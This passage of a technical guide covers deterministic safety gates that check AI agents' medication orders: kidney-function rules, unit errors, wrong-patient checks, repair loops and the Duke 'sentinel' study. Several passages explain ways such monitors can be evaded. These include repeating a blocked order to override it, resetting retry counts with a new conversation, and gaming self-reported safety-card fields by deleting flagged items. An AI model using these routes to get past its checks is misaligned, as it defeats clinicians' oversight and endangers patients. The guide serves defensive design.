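| Kidney result | A result exists | Reject and ask for a blood test |
| Age of the result | The newest sample is recent enough for this rule | Reject and ask for a new test |
| Unit | The unit is known and the value is plausible | Handoff |
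| Drug | The drug code leads to a list of ingredients | Handoff to a pharmacist |
| Allergies | Someone has recorded either an allergy or "none known" | Handoff |
| Stability | Creatinine isn't rising or falling quickly | Handoff |

If a patient needs the drug urgently, the two rejections that ask for a test should become handoffs as well.

### The wrong patient

The simplified gate described earlier can approve an order for the wrong patient, because it looks up the record of whichever patient the order names, and the agent fills in that field. If the agent enters another patient's number, the gate checks that patient's kidney function. If it is normal, the metformin order goes into the wrong chart, and the log shows no error.

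Models are poor at noticing such mix-ups. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested six models on copying diagnosis codes from the headers of emergency visits into patient records, over 1.2 million tool calls in all. The agents worked through ten visits at a time, all from one patient, and could write "UNKNOWN" if unsure. The researchers then altered one of the ten visits by giving it another patient's header, changing one digit of the record number or shifting the patient's age.

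GPT-4.1 answered "UNKNOWN" in 17.4% of runs with a swapped header and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swaps and under 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but a developer doesn't need to rely on that. One line of code can compare two record numbers and catch a one-digit change every time. Catching the altered age requires a second check, which compares the age with the date of birth in the registration data.

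An even safer design gives the agent no patient field. The software can record the patient's identity when the clinician opens the chart and attach it to every tool call. *CliniCARE-Bench* similarly limits retrieval with tools that return data only for the patient in question. If an agent submits an order for someone else, the gate should reject it outright, since no clinical reason could justify it.

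This doesn't help when a person opens the wrong chart. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a provider who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn listed as "MC Jane Doe" (MC stands for male child), mistaking the baby for his mother. Every identifier on that order would have matched. A rule with an age limit, like the metformin rule that hands over any patient under 18, could have stopped the order.

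A mislabelled blood tube is also hard to catch, because the result has the right format and a recent date even though the creatinine value is another person's. Comparing it with the patient's earlier results may reveal the error. If creatinine drops from 2.1 to 0.7 mg/dL overnight, a clinician should find out why before anyone relies on the new value.

### Missing and old results

Code can easily turn a missing result into a pass. In most programming languages, a missing number may be stored as NaN ("not a number"), and every "less than" comparison with NaN is false. A rule that rejects orders when eGFR is less than 30 would therefore let through an order with a missing eGFR. Filling gaps with zero, as Quadri and colleagues did for wound measurements, is no safer, because a creatinine of zero makes the eGFR formula either crash or return infinity. The metformin rule avoids these problems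 by testing for a missing value before it compares anything.

Medical calculators often treat findings that a note doesn't mention as normal. In Vera Zúñiga's test on 1,200 invented cases, this convention put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. Recording these findings as unknown and asking the simulated doctor about them reduced that to 0.1%. Language models make a related mistake even without this convention. All 16 systems in *CliniCARE-Bench* were more likely to give a definite verdict when the record couldn't support one than to withhold a verdict when it could.

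A gate needs to ask for missing data only when the answer could change its decision. Vera Zúñiga's code works out the range of results that the missing inputs allow and asks only if that range covers more than one category. This cut the number of questions from 1.78 to 0.92 per case, with the same accuracy. Suppose nobody has weighed the 82-year-old woman, but she is clearly between 40 and 70 kg. With a creatinine of 1.4, her Cockcroft–Gault clearance could be anywhere from about 20 to 34, so a rule with a limit of 30 needs her weight. With a creatinine of 3.0, it would be between 9 and 16, so the rule can reject the order without asking.

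How often a gate would have to request missing information depends on the records. Of the 584 published case reports in the same study, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. A metformin rule should have enough information more often, because it would use hospital charts rather than case reports, and a kidney rule doesn't need some of the findings that a chest pain score does.

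The gate has to find the newest kidney result first and then check its age, because an age limit alone can let an older result through. The metformin label asks for a kidney test at least once a year, so a developer might accept any result from the past 12 months. Under that rule, the 71-year-old woman's eleven-month-old value of 52 would pass. Zheng and colleagues likewise describe a kidney limit as a link between the order and the most recent laboratory result.

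The gate should use the date of the blood draw to find the newest result. If a clerk files another hospital's letter today, a result from last spring may carry today's date. The gate should also skip results that the laboratory has cancelled or replaced. The maximum age of a result should depend on the drug and the setting. A year may be reasonable for a stable outpatient on metformin, but a three-day-old result may be useless for someone on a ward taking vancomycin.

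*Logit-Boundary Geometric Belief Interfaces and Sparse Sheaf-Enclave Protocols* (2026) proposes a design for exchanging records and uses metformin as one example. The design classes the kidney result as present, expired or missing. If the result is missing, the system sends the metformin order for review and may record that it declined to act, but it doesn't write the order to the chart.

### Units

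US laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL, and many other countries use µmol/L. One mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L, so the 82-year-old woman's creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL is about 124 µmol/L.

Suppose that her result comes from another hospital and the connection between the two systems labels it "1.4 µmol/L". The gate's code correctly converts this to 0.016 mg/dL and puts it into the eGFR formula:

142 × (0.016 / 0.7)^(−0.241) × 0.9938^82 × 1.012 ≈ 215

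Her real eGFR is 37.6, so the metformin rule should have warned against starting the drug, but with the mislabelled result it allows the order without a warning. The effect on the meloxicam order is worse. If the hospital's NSAID policy sets a limit of 30 mL/min on Cockcroft–Gault clearance, her real value of 24.5 should send the order to a clinician. The mislabelled result gives a clearance of about 2,160 mL/min, so the order goes through as a false permit.

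A plausibility range catches this error. An eGFR of 215 is nearly twice the average for people in their twenties, and no living adult has a creatinine of 0.016 mg/dL. If the gate accepts only creatinine values between, say, 0.2 and 25 mg/dL, it will stop and hand the order over. The same range catches the opposite error, in which 124 µmol/L is read as 124 mg/dL and eGFR drops to about 0.2.

If the code silently corrected the unit, it would hide a faulty connection that may be mislabelling other tests too, even if it usually guessed right for creatinine, where few values are plausible in both units. Gerlach and Fischer's gateway for hospital devices is more cautious. It gives a measurement a clinical name only if its code, source and unit all match a manually prepared table, and it marks anything else as unmapped.

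Some unit errors produce plausible numbers. The woman weighs 50 kg, or 110 pounds. If someone types 110 into the kilogram field, her calculated clearance rises from 24.5 to about 54 and she passes a limit of 30. A range check wouldn't catch this because many adults weigh 110 kg, but comparing the entry with her last recorded weight would.

### Which drug, and which allergies

The metformin rule begins by allowing any order that doesn't contain metformin. If the gate doesn't recognise a drug, it has no ingredients to check, so the rule would allow the order even if the drug contained metformin. The code needs three possible results (contains metformin, doesn't contain it, unknown) and should send unknown cases to a pharmacist.

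To find the ingredients, the gate looks up the order's drug code in a dictionary such as RxNorm, the standard US list of drug names and codes. This handles brand names and combinations such as Jentadueto, as long as the dictionary is up to date. If a hospital updates it only twice a year, the gate won't recognise some new brands for months. Holding those orders for a pharmacist creates extra work, but letting them through could allow the substitution that the ingredient check is meant to prevent.

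The agent usually chooses the code, and Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that leading models are poor at medical coding. An agent might write "linagliptin 5 mg" in the visible part of the order but attach the code for a tablet that also contains metformin. The doctor would then approve linagliptin alone, and the pharmacy might dispense the combination. The order system can prevent this by generating the visible name from the code. If the agent supplies both, the gate should reject any order where the name and code don't match.

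The patient's existing medicines need the same treatment, because the painkiller rule depends on whether she takes a diuretic and a RAS inhibitor. Home medicines are often listed as free text, and over-the-counter drugs may not be listed at all. Sending the pharmacist every order for a patient with an uncoded item on the list would create too many reviews over products such as fish oil and vitamins. It makes more sense to code the list at admission and treat uncoded items as a problem only for rules that depend on it. The gate will still miss ibuprofen that nobody has recorded.

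Allergy lists may be too incomplete for a safety rule to rely on. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere et al., 2018), a review of 69 articles, describes a hospital where 114 of 117 allergy boxes were only partly complete and the other three were blank. A blank box may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. Of the five coding systems that the review compares, only SNOMED CT has a code for "allergies not known". The gate should accept a recorded "no known allergies", but if the box is empty, it should hand the order to a person so that they can ask the patient.

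Charts can also list allergies that patients don't have. Légat and colleagues describe patients whose skin tests had ruled out a penicillin allergy. Staff had put the allergy back on the charts of 20 of the 55 who returned to the hospital within a year. Doctors also record ordinary side effects as allergies. Metformin often causes diarrhoea, and if someone has entered that as an allergy, the metformin rule will reject the drug as contraindicated. The rule should therefore check the type of reaction as well as the drug, and hand over the order if the type is missing.

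### When creatinine is still changing

An eGFR can be wrong even when the blood result is correct, recent and in the right unit. The formula assumes that the kidneys remove creatinine as fast as the muscles produce it. When the kidneys suddenly fail, creatinine takes time to build up, and until it does, the formula overestimates kidney function.

Suppose that the 82-year-old woman's creatinine is normally 0.8 mg/dL, which gives an eGFR of about 74. Her muscles produce roughly 500 mg of creatinine a day, and it spreads through about 25 litres of body water. If her kidneys stopped completely, her creatinine would rise by about

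500 mg / 250 dL = 2 mg/dL per day

Four hours later her creatinine would be about 1.1, and the formula would give an eGFR of 50. The metformin rule would allow the order without a warning, although her kidneys were filtering nothing. After a full day her creatinine would be 2.8, and the formula would still give an eGFR of 16. In real patients creatinine often rises more slowly than this simple calculation suggests, so the estimate can stay wrong for longer.

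The error reverses during recovery. Creatinine stays high for a while after the kidneys start working again, so a rule based on eGFR may keep an antibiotic at a dose that has become too low.

The standard definition of acute kidney injury comes from the international guideline group KDIGO (2012). A patient has it if any of these is true:

- Creatinine has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours.
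- Creatinine has reached at least 1.5 times its baseline, and the rise is known or presumed to have happened within the past seven days.
- Urine output has been below 0.5 mL per kg of body weight per hour for six hours.

KDIGO is preparing its first major update since then. In the draft it released for comment, KDIGO (2026) also counts abnormalities of kidney structure, asks doctors to establish a baseline creatinine for every patient with suspected injury, and suggests measuring cystatin C when creatinine is less accurate. A hospital that codes the 2012 criteria should expect to revise them.

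A gate can use the current criteria to decide whether to trust eGFR at all:

```
function kidney_trend(patient):
    if urine output < 0.5 mL/kg/hour for 6 hours:
        return "changing"

    now = latest blood creatinine
    if there are no earlier results from the past year:
        return "unknown"

    if now differs by 0.3 mg/dL or more from any result in the past 48 hours:
        return "changing"

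    baseline = lowest result in the past 7 days,
               or the median of the past year if there is none
    if now >= 1.5 × baseline:
        return "changing"

    return "no sign of change"
```

The definition covers only rises, but the 48-hour test also checks for falls because eGFR is unreliable in both cases. The metformin rule would call this function after checking whether eGFR is below 30. It would still reject the order if so, and would hand it to a clinician if eGFR is higher but the trend is "changing". In the example, the rise from 0.8 to 1.1 is exactly 0.3, so the order goes to a clinician.

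A rule that checks for a creatinine rise of at least 0.3 would miss a patient whose creatinine rose from 1.1 to 1.4, because ordinary computer arithmetic calculates 1.4 − 1.1 as 0.2999999999999998. Storing creatinine as a whole number of hundredths avoids this.

The year-long baseline also affects the 71-year-old woman. Her eGFR fell from 52 to 27, which corresponds to creatinine rising from about 1.1 to about 1.95, or 1.7 times the earlier value. Her kidney function may have declined slowly over eleven months or dropped suddenly this week, and two results can't show which. KDIGO (2024) warns against assuming from a single abnormal result that kidney disease is chronic. The gate rejects her metformin either way, but the drop is a reason to repeat the test within days.

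An "unknown" trend calls for some judgement. If a healthy outpatient's first-ever eGFR is 95, the missing trend is hardly a reason to stop a metformin order, but it may well be one for a patient who arrived by ambulance this morning.

In intensive care, the doses doctors prescribe often conflict with fixed kidney-dose tables. In *Renal Dose-Adjustment Concordance in Critically Ill Patients with AKI and CKD*, Amirzadeh, Sahraei and Ahmadi (2026) compared 414 drug regimens with standard references, using the Cockcroft–Gault equation to estimate kidney function. The regimens came from 80 intensive care patients in Tehran, 55 of whom had acute kidney injury. The dose didn't match the references in 211 regimens (51%), with 125 lower than recommended and 86 higher.

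Amirzadeh and colleagues don't call these mismatches errors. Two patients with the same estimate may clear a drug at different speeds if one is getting worse and the other recovering, and nobody measured drug levels. A gate that enforced the tables as hard limits would have stopped half of these orders without good evidence that they were wrong.

The 51% may be too high, though. The paper lists 13 drugs individually, and only 71 of their 244 regimens (29%) failed to match. The total reaches 51% only if 82% of the other 170 regimens also failed, but the paper's summary reports that vancomycin had the highest rate of any drug, at 41%. Even at 29%, hard dose limits would suit these patients poorly. A handoff that shows the clinician recent creatinine values and urine output would be more useful.

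### Rechecking orders already in force

The gate checks an order once, but a patient may take metformin for years. If their eGFR later falls from 58 to 26, the change triggers no tool call, so the gate does not run again.

The hospital needs a second program that runs when a new result arrives. It rechecks each of the patient's active orders against the same rules, using the new value. It should also run when someone corrects an old result, changes the patient's weight or adds an allergy. New drugs need no separate trigger, as long as the gate checks the whole medication list, including the new drug, when someone orders it.

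English hospitals already do part of this. NICE's *Quality statement 3* (2023) describes a mandatory national algorithm that checks laboratory data in real time and issues a warning when it detects possible acute kidney injury. At stage 2, when creatinine is at least twice its baseline, patients should be reviewed by a clinician within six hours if they are acutely ill or in hospital, and within 24 hours if they are stable. The algorithm uses only creatinine. A program that also read the medication list could show the clinician which drugs need attention first.

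A failed recheck shouldn't simply cancel the order, because stopping a drug changes the patient's treatment, while refusing a new order leaves it as it was. A few missed doses of metformin do little harm, so the software could reasonably hold the next dose until someone decides. Stopping apixaban could allow a stroke, so a clinician should decide while the drug continues, unless the hospital has decided otherwise for a particular danger.

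Rechecks also matter when kidneys recover. Among the Tehran patients who had acute kidney injury without chronic disease, average creatinine fell from 2.66 to 2.13 mg/dL in a week, although that change could be due to chance. In a patient with that change, the Cockcroft–Gault estimate would rise by a quarter. An antibiotic dose lowered on the first day and not rechecked might then be too low to treat the infection. A program that checks only for doses above the limit would miss the underdose.

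## Repairing, blocking or handing over a rejected action

After the gate rejects the 71-year-old woman's metformin order, she still has high blood sugar and no new treatment. The next step should depend on why the order failed. In this case, the agent can fix the problem by choosing another drug. If it had placed the order in another patient's chart, it might have confused the two patients, and the rest of its plan would be suspect too.

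### Four verdicts

The code described so far returned "reject" in both cases. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) use a scheme of four verdicts to distinguish the two cases in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*. They tested the scheme at Duke University on answers from language models.

| Verdict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action goes ahead | Linagliptin for the 71-year-old woman |
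| Repair | The agent receives the reason and may try again | Metformin at an eGFR of 27 |
| Escalate | A clinician decides (a handoff) | Meloxicam 7.5 mg for a patient on haemodialysis |
| Block | The action stops and the agent may not retry | An order for a different patient |

One action can fail several checks, so the verdicts need an order of priority. In the Duke scheme, block overrides escalate, escalate overrides repair, and the action goes ahead only if it passes every check. If the meloxicam order also lacked a frequency, it would go straight to a clinician with the frequency still missing. A hospital could let the agent add the frequency first, but the clinician would then see the order later.

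A system that blocks an action should tell someone, because the patient may still need the treatment. *ClinGuard*, from the same Duke group, escalates each veto (its name for a block) to a named person.

Designs also differ in how many faults they report at once. *ClinGuard* stops at the first failed check, while the software that Wu and colleagues tested runs the remaining checks and lists all the faults in one message. If an order breaks three rules and the agent may revise it only twice, reporting one fault at a time means that the agent learns of the third after its last revision. With all three listed in the first rejection, it may be able to correct the order in one revision.

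### One order through the repair loop

With a limit of two repairs, as in the Duke study, the loop looks like this in simplified form:

```
function submit(order):
    for attempt = 1, 2, 3:
        results = every rule's verdict on the order
        save the order and results in the log

        if any verdict is block:
            alert a clinician
            return stopped
        if any verdict is escalate:
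            return handoff(order, results)
        if every verdict is allow:
            return execute(order)

        if attempt < 3:
            order = agent's next proposal, given all the reasons

    return handoff(all three orders and the reasons)
```

The agent's first order is metformin 500 mg twice a day. The metformin rule returns "repair", with the reason "contraindicated: eGFR 27 on Tuesday, limit 30". The agent then orders Jentadueto. The gate looks up the tablet's ingredients, finds metformin and returns "repair" again. On its last attempt the agent orders linagliptin alone, which needs no dose change in kidney disease. Every rule allows it, so the order goes to the doctor for approval. If the rules had rejected this order too, the doctor would have received all three orders and the reasons they were rejected.

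The doctor should see the failed attempts even when the final attempt passes. They suggest that the agent planned the patient's treatment around an eGFR of 52, so its advice on her other drugs may also rest on that old value.

Without a limit on retries, an agent can be blocked by the same gate repeatedly, as happened in the airline test by Reddy and colleagues. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a design for chatbots that advise patients, allows three rewrites and then tells the patient to consult a professional. However, it uses language models rather than fixed rules to judge the answers.

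*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for enforcing procedures on agents, offers several settings for handling rejected actions. One returns the reason for the rejection and halts the run after a set number of blocked attempts. Another blocks a call once with a warning, but executes it if the agent's next call is identical, treating the repeat as a deliberate override. That setting would be dangerous for a hard rule, because the agent could bypass the metformin limit by placing the same order twice in a row.

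The gate should also keep the count itself, for each patient and task. If the count is kept per conversation, the agent can reset it by starting a new conversation.

### What the rejection message should contain

The content of the message makes a large difference. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases step by step to clinical AI systems and stopped at each system's first serious error. They then gave the same system different kinds of feedback and let it continue. Raters with clinical backgrounds judged 150 such errors, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

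| Outcome | Told only to reconsider | Told the problem, the right action and why |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error gone and the decision defensible | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated safety problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The format hardly mattered, since the same content written as ordinary prose fixed 72.6% of the errors. A typical gate message falls between the two columns. It gives the limit and the patient's value but not the right treatment, so 73.6% is probably an overestimate for a rule like the metformin one. The hospital could add acceptable alternatives to the message, but it would then have to maintain treatment advice as well as limits.

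The risk in the last row applies to repairs in general. The corrections themselves were seldom at fault, but Chen and colleagues think the systems kept relying on them after new results had made them out of date. Claims unsupported by the latest evidence were indeed more common among the new problems that followed a full correction (21% against 13%). The size of the effect is uncertain, as the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points. Ten raters who judged the same 50 errors also agreed only slightly better than chance on which were potentially harmful. The finding is still a good reason to run every rule on a repaired order, not only the rule that rejected the first version.

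A vague message can also stop an agent from completing its task. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built a layer of code that checks what a simulated record system returns to an agent. If the layer couldn't verify a response, it replaced the system's detailed error with a generic one. In one set of tasks with deliberate tool faults, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 481 of 732 runs without the layer and 297 with it. In the logs, the agent repeated the same invalid request and never placed the order.

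Forbidden changes to the record fell from 12 to zero in the same test, so the layer would have looked successful if only safety had been measured. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved from 519 to 726 successes with the layer, so the damage depended on the model. Zhan and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the detailed errors.

### When another attempt can't help

The agent can't repair some faults. *ClinGuard* reports on 674 simulated transactions, mostly to prepare transfers from hospital to a nursing facility, of which 656 entered the repair loop. These went through 2.5 rounds on average, and the agent fixed at least one violation in 94.4% of them. Yet the software approved none of the 674, partly because the records lacked documents such as insurance details and a screening form required before admission. A language model can't supply a screening that nobody has carried out, and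 making one up would be worse than leaving it out.

*ClinGuard* gives a fairly good sample repair message, which names the missing form, tells the agent to attach it before trying again, and comes with a draft task for staff to complete the form. Sending such cases to a person on the first attempt would be simpler. The checks took about a tenth of a second of each transaction's roughly 25 seconds, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the model.

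A timeout needs different treatment from a rejection. If the record system doesn't reply, the order may still have gone through, and a second attempt could give the patient a double prescription. Zhan and colleagues simulated 60 cases in which the system saved the entry but the reply got lost. With automatic retries, an agent based on Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates. With their layer, which compares the record before and after the attempt, it created none. But the comparison works only if new entries appear immediately. When the researchers briefly hid the saved entry, all four models they tested failed in all 60 cases. If the software can't establish whether an order went through, a clinician should therefore take over.

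### The Duke experiment

In an August 2026 preprint, Wu and colleagues describe the sentinel, software that checks a model's written answer before the user sees it. With each answer, the model must fill in a "safety card", a form with seven fields that include the type of advice, the model's confidence, any missing information and the patient's identifier. The sentinel has 15 fixed conditions, of which 14 belong to the five gates below and the last is the limit of two repairs.

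| Gate | Conditions | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | The card is complete and readable by software |
| Authority | 3 | No diagnoses or treatment advice go directly to patients; advice to seek care says so clearly; the text matches the declared type of advice |
| Completeness | 4 | The model doesn't advise treatment when its card lists missing information, and handles low confidence, contradictions and old data cautiously |
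| Tools | 2 | Tool calls concern the right patient, and a diagnosis or treatment rests on at least one source checked with a tool |
| Consistency | 4 | Answers to two versions of a case differ sensibly, for example when one version lacks a fact |

These are rules of conduct, not clinical limits such as "no metformin below an eGFR of 30". The study therefore tests the four verdicts and the repair loop much better than it tests drug rules.

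Five models each answered two sets of 200 cases. One set was synthetic, with 25 cases for each of eight kinds of harm, such as missed emergencies and medication errors, and the other was derived from real hospital records. The researchers tested three set-ups: blocking alone, up to two repairs, and repairs with extra instructions on how to produce a valid card. They recommend the third set-up.

They also scored each set-up with and without handoff. With handoff, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every blocked or escalated answer. Without handoff, the user would get the model's answer anyway. The table shows the share of cases with a violation in the recommended set-up.

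| Model | Synthetic: no sentinel | With handoff | Without handoff | Records: no sentinel | With handoff | Without handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 69.5% | 2.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 1.0% | 36.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
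| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On the synthetic cases, Qwen looks almost as safe as Claude with handoff (2.5% against 0.0%) but much less safe without it (49.5% against 0.5%).

A larger test used 2,935 cases based on 645 patient encounters at three US hospitals. Llama 3.1 70B, a bigger model, had violations in 24.9% of cases without the sentinel. With repairs, the rate fell to 0.0% with handoff and 2.4% without it. The 8B version also had a violation rate of 0.0% with handoff, but the sentinel let through only about 36% of its answers, compared with 98% for the 70B model.

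### Why Qwen and Claude ended so far apart

The difference shows up in what happened to the 200 synthetic cases with ordinary repairs, before the researchers added the extra instructions.

| Model | Blocked outright | Sent for repair | Repaired successfully | Violations without handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 | 103 | 5 | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 22 | 21 | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 0 | 48 | 21 | 13.0% |
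| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 22 | 21 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0 | 24 | 21 | 2.0% |

Claude repaired 21 of 22 answers and Qwen only five of 103. Qwen's most common fault on these cases was a malformed safety card, and the repair step needs a readable one. Claude's cards were always well formed, so the sentinel could identify a specific fault for Claude to correct. The extra instructions raised the share of Qwen's answers that passed from 21.5% to 51.5%.

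Wu and colleagues conclude that repair success explains how the models rank without handoff, but Llama 8B is an exception. It repaired answers as reliably as Claude did, yet its violation rate was 34.5% because the sentinel blocked 69 of its answers without offering a repair. The sentinel blocks outright only when the patient identifier in a tool call doesn't match the patient in the session. Llama may really have confused patients that often, or it may just have filled in the identifier badly. Giving the agent no patient field to fill in would probably prevent many of these blocks.

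### The workload that handoffs create

The low rates with handoff depend on somebody dealing with everything the sentinel stops. In the recommended set-up, the shares were as follows.

| Model | Synthetic: blocked | Synthetic: escalated | Records: blocked | Records: escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | 18.5% | 32.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5% | 0.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
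| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Suppose a clinic handles 500 requests a day and a clinician spends five minutes on each one the sentinel stops. At the rates for the synthetic cases, Qwen would create about 240 handoffs a day, which would take 20 hours, and Claude would create seven or eight, which would take less than 40 minutes. At its rate for the record-based cases, Claude would create about two hours of work a day. A free model that runs on the hospital's own computers could therefore cost far more than a paid one once the clinic counts staff time.

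Wu and colleagues suggest that a supervised system can tolerate escalation rates of 20–30% if staff are available, but no clinician received a case during the experiment, so they didn't measure workload. Clinicians facing dozens of handoffs an hour might start approving them without much thought, and the low violation rates would then mean little.

### What a violation rate of 0% means

Wu and colleagues appear to score the results using the same conditions that decide which answers get through. They break down the unsupervised models' violations by these conditions and write that a low rate "means the sentinel's invariant checks passed".

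The reported rates also suggest that the score probably counts a block as a violation whatever the answer contained. For Qwen, Llama 8B and Meditron, the rate without handoff is identical, in all 18 comparisons, to the rate obtained by counting every blocked or escalated answer as a violation. An independent judge would probably have found at least a few of those answers acceptable. Also, when the sentinel only blocks and there is no handoff, users should get Qwen's original answers, so its rate on the synthetic cases should stay at 65.0%, but the paper gives 82.0%. Qwen's 49.5% is therefore best read as the share of cases the sentinel couldn't clear, not the share of dangerous answers.

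With handoff, a violation rate near zero is almost automatic, because the software replaces answers that fail its conditions with a harmless message and then applies the same conditions to the result. It could score 0% even if it replaced every answer. It nearly did so in a test on 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with scoring criteria written by physicians. The sentinel stopped about 90% of Llama 8B's answers, and the violation rate was 0.0%. The supervised and unsupervised versions of the model all scored between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 1 on HealthBench's own scale.

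The violation rates without the sentinel are also hard to interpret, because a formatting error counts as a violation. When the researchers trained Llama 8B further on safety examples, its violation rate without the sentinel on MedAgentBench rose from 12.7% to 51.0%. They found that the training had damaged the format of its cards but left its clinical reasoning intact. After they added 400 examples of correct formatting, the rate fell to 4.7%.

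The safety card also weakens the checks, because some of them rely on fields that the model fills in. One condition forbids treatment advice when the card lists missing information, but a model that overlooks a missing creatinine result leaves that field empty and passes. An overconfident model likewise passes the condition on low confidence. Even the wrong-patient check may depend on the model, because the card has a field for the identifier used in tool calls.

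Repair can make this worse. If the sentinel flags an answer for recommending treatment despite missing information, the model can look up the information, withdraw the recommendation, or delete the item from the card. All three may count as successful repairs, and the reported success rates don't separate them.

Some conditions are more independent. The sentinel searches the answer itself for dosing language and for 14 phrases used to tell a patient to seek care, though this has the usual weakness of word filters. A hospital could also take some facts, such as whether a recent eGFR exists, from the record instead of the card, but it has no such source for the model's confidence.

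### What a physician found

The most useful independent evidence is a small review in which one emergency physician rated 50 outputs from the three-hospital test of Llama 70B. The outputs came from the set-up where the violation rate with handoff was 0.0%. The physician saw the case and the final output but not the sentinel's verdict.

The physician reviewed 30 of the about 2,880 answers that the sentinel allowed in that test and rated five as potentially harmful, two of them at the most severe level. The errors included a misread laboratory result, missed signs of an acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the share of potentially harmful answers runs from 7% to 34%, and a second physician might have judged some of them differently. Even the low end would mean roughly 200 potentially harmful answers among all those allowed. A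 specific drug rule might have caught the unsuitable drug, but a fixed rule would probably have missed the neurological case unless the warning signs were already in structured fields.

The other 20 outputs came from cases that the sentinel had blocked or escalated. The physician rated none as harmful and all 20 as lacking critical information. Both results are unsurprising, because the physician saw only the fixed message, not the original answer, so the review can't show how many of the original answers were sound.

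"Please consult your healthcare provider" is also a poor handoff, because the next person has to start over. For the 71-year-old woman, the doctor should receive the rejected order, the rule it broke, the eGFR of 27 and its date, and any alternatives the agent tried. The handoff also needs a named recipient and a deadline. *ClinGuard*'s sample configuration gives a nursing facility four hours to acknowledge a referral before the case goes to a case manager. Four hours would be fine for a metformin decision but far too long for a patient with sepsis waiting for an antibiotic.

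## Harm done by rules that block too much

A slow handoff can harm a patient even when the rule that triggered it is medically sound. The best evidence comes from order systems that blocked or warned human prescribers years before anyone connected a language model to one.

### The warfarin trial

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned prescribers who ordered the two together, but some went ahead anyway. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a stronger measure, which was to have the order system block the second drug. In August 2006, researchers at two Philadelphia hospitals assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the block or the existing phone calls.

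Clinicians saw a refusal message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, described the block as a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method. They could phone the pharmacist or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They used the Pneumocystis exception for only seven alerts.

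The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the blocked group, and in 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group where the block would have triggered. The block therefore prevented about 85 reorders, though its effect faded after the first three months.

The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after six of the planned seven months because four patients had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it when it was needed to prevent infection. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the comparison group without the block.

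The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the four who missed or waited for treatment were about 8% of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 19%. The main result doesn't show these cases, because a doctor giving up on an antibiotic the patient needed counted as a desired response. The trial is good evidence that a block can delay necessary treatment. Nobody established how many bleeds this block prevented, so the trial is weak evidence about whether it did more harm than good, and Strom and Schinnar also consider that unclear.

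The message may have contributed to the delays. It told doctors ordering the antibiotic to call the pharmacy if the need was urgent, but it told doctors ordering warfarin only to stop the antibiotic, which left them no obvious way to order warfarin for a patient who needed both. Warfarin was the drug in 78 of the 83 reorders in the blocked group, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. After the trial, the hospitals relied on phone calls again. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, and some of them, such as people with HIV, had good reason to.

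### Kidney alerts in Boston

The warfarin rule covered only one pair of drugs, so a study of kidney alerts in Boston gives a better idea of how many justified orders a broad set of hard rules might stop. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) analysed three years of prescribing at 36 primary care practices. The software calculated each patient's creatinine clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula. If clearance was below 50 mL/min, the software adjusted the suggested dose or frequency of affected drugs and offered substitutes. Prescribers could still go ahead with their original orders.

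Prescribers overrode 3,221 of the 4,120 alerts (78.2%). The researchers reviewed 289 of these overrides against the patients' charts, checking six months of kidney results, whether the patient had tolerated the drug before and whether the prescriber had tried a substitute. They judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those, the patient's kidney function had dipped briefly below the drug's limit or was close to it.

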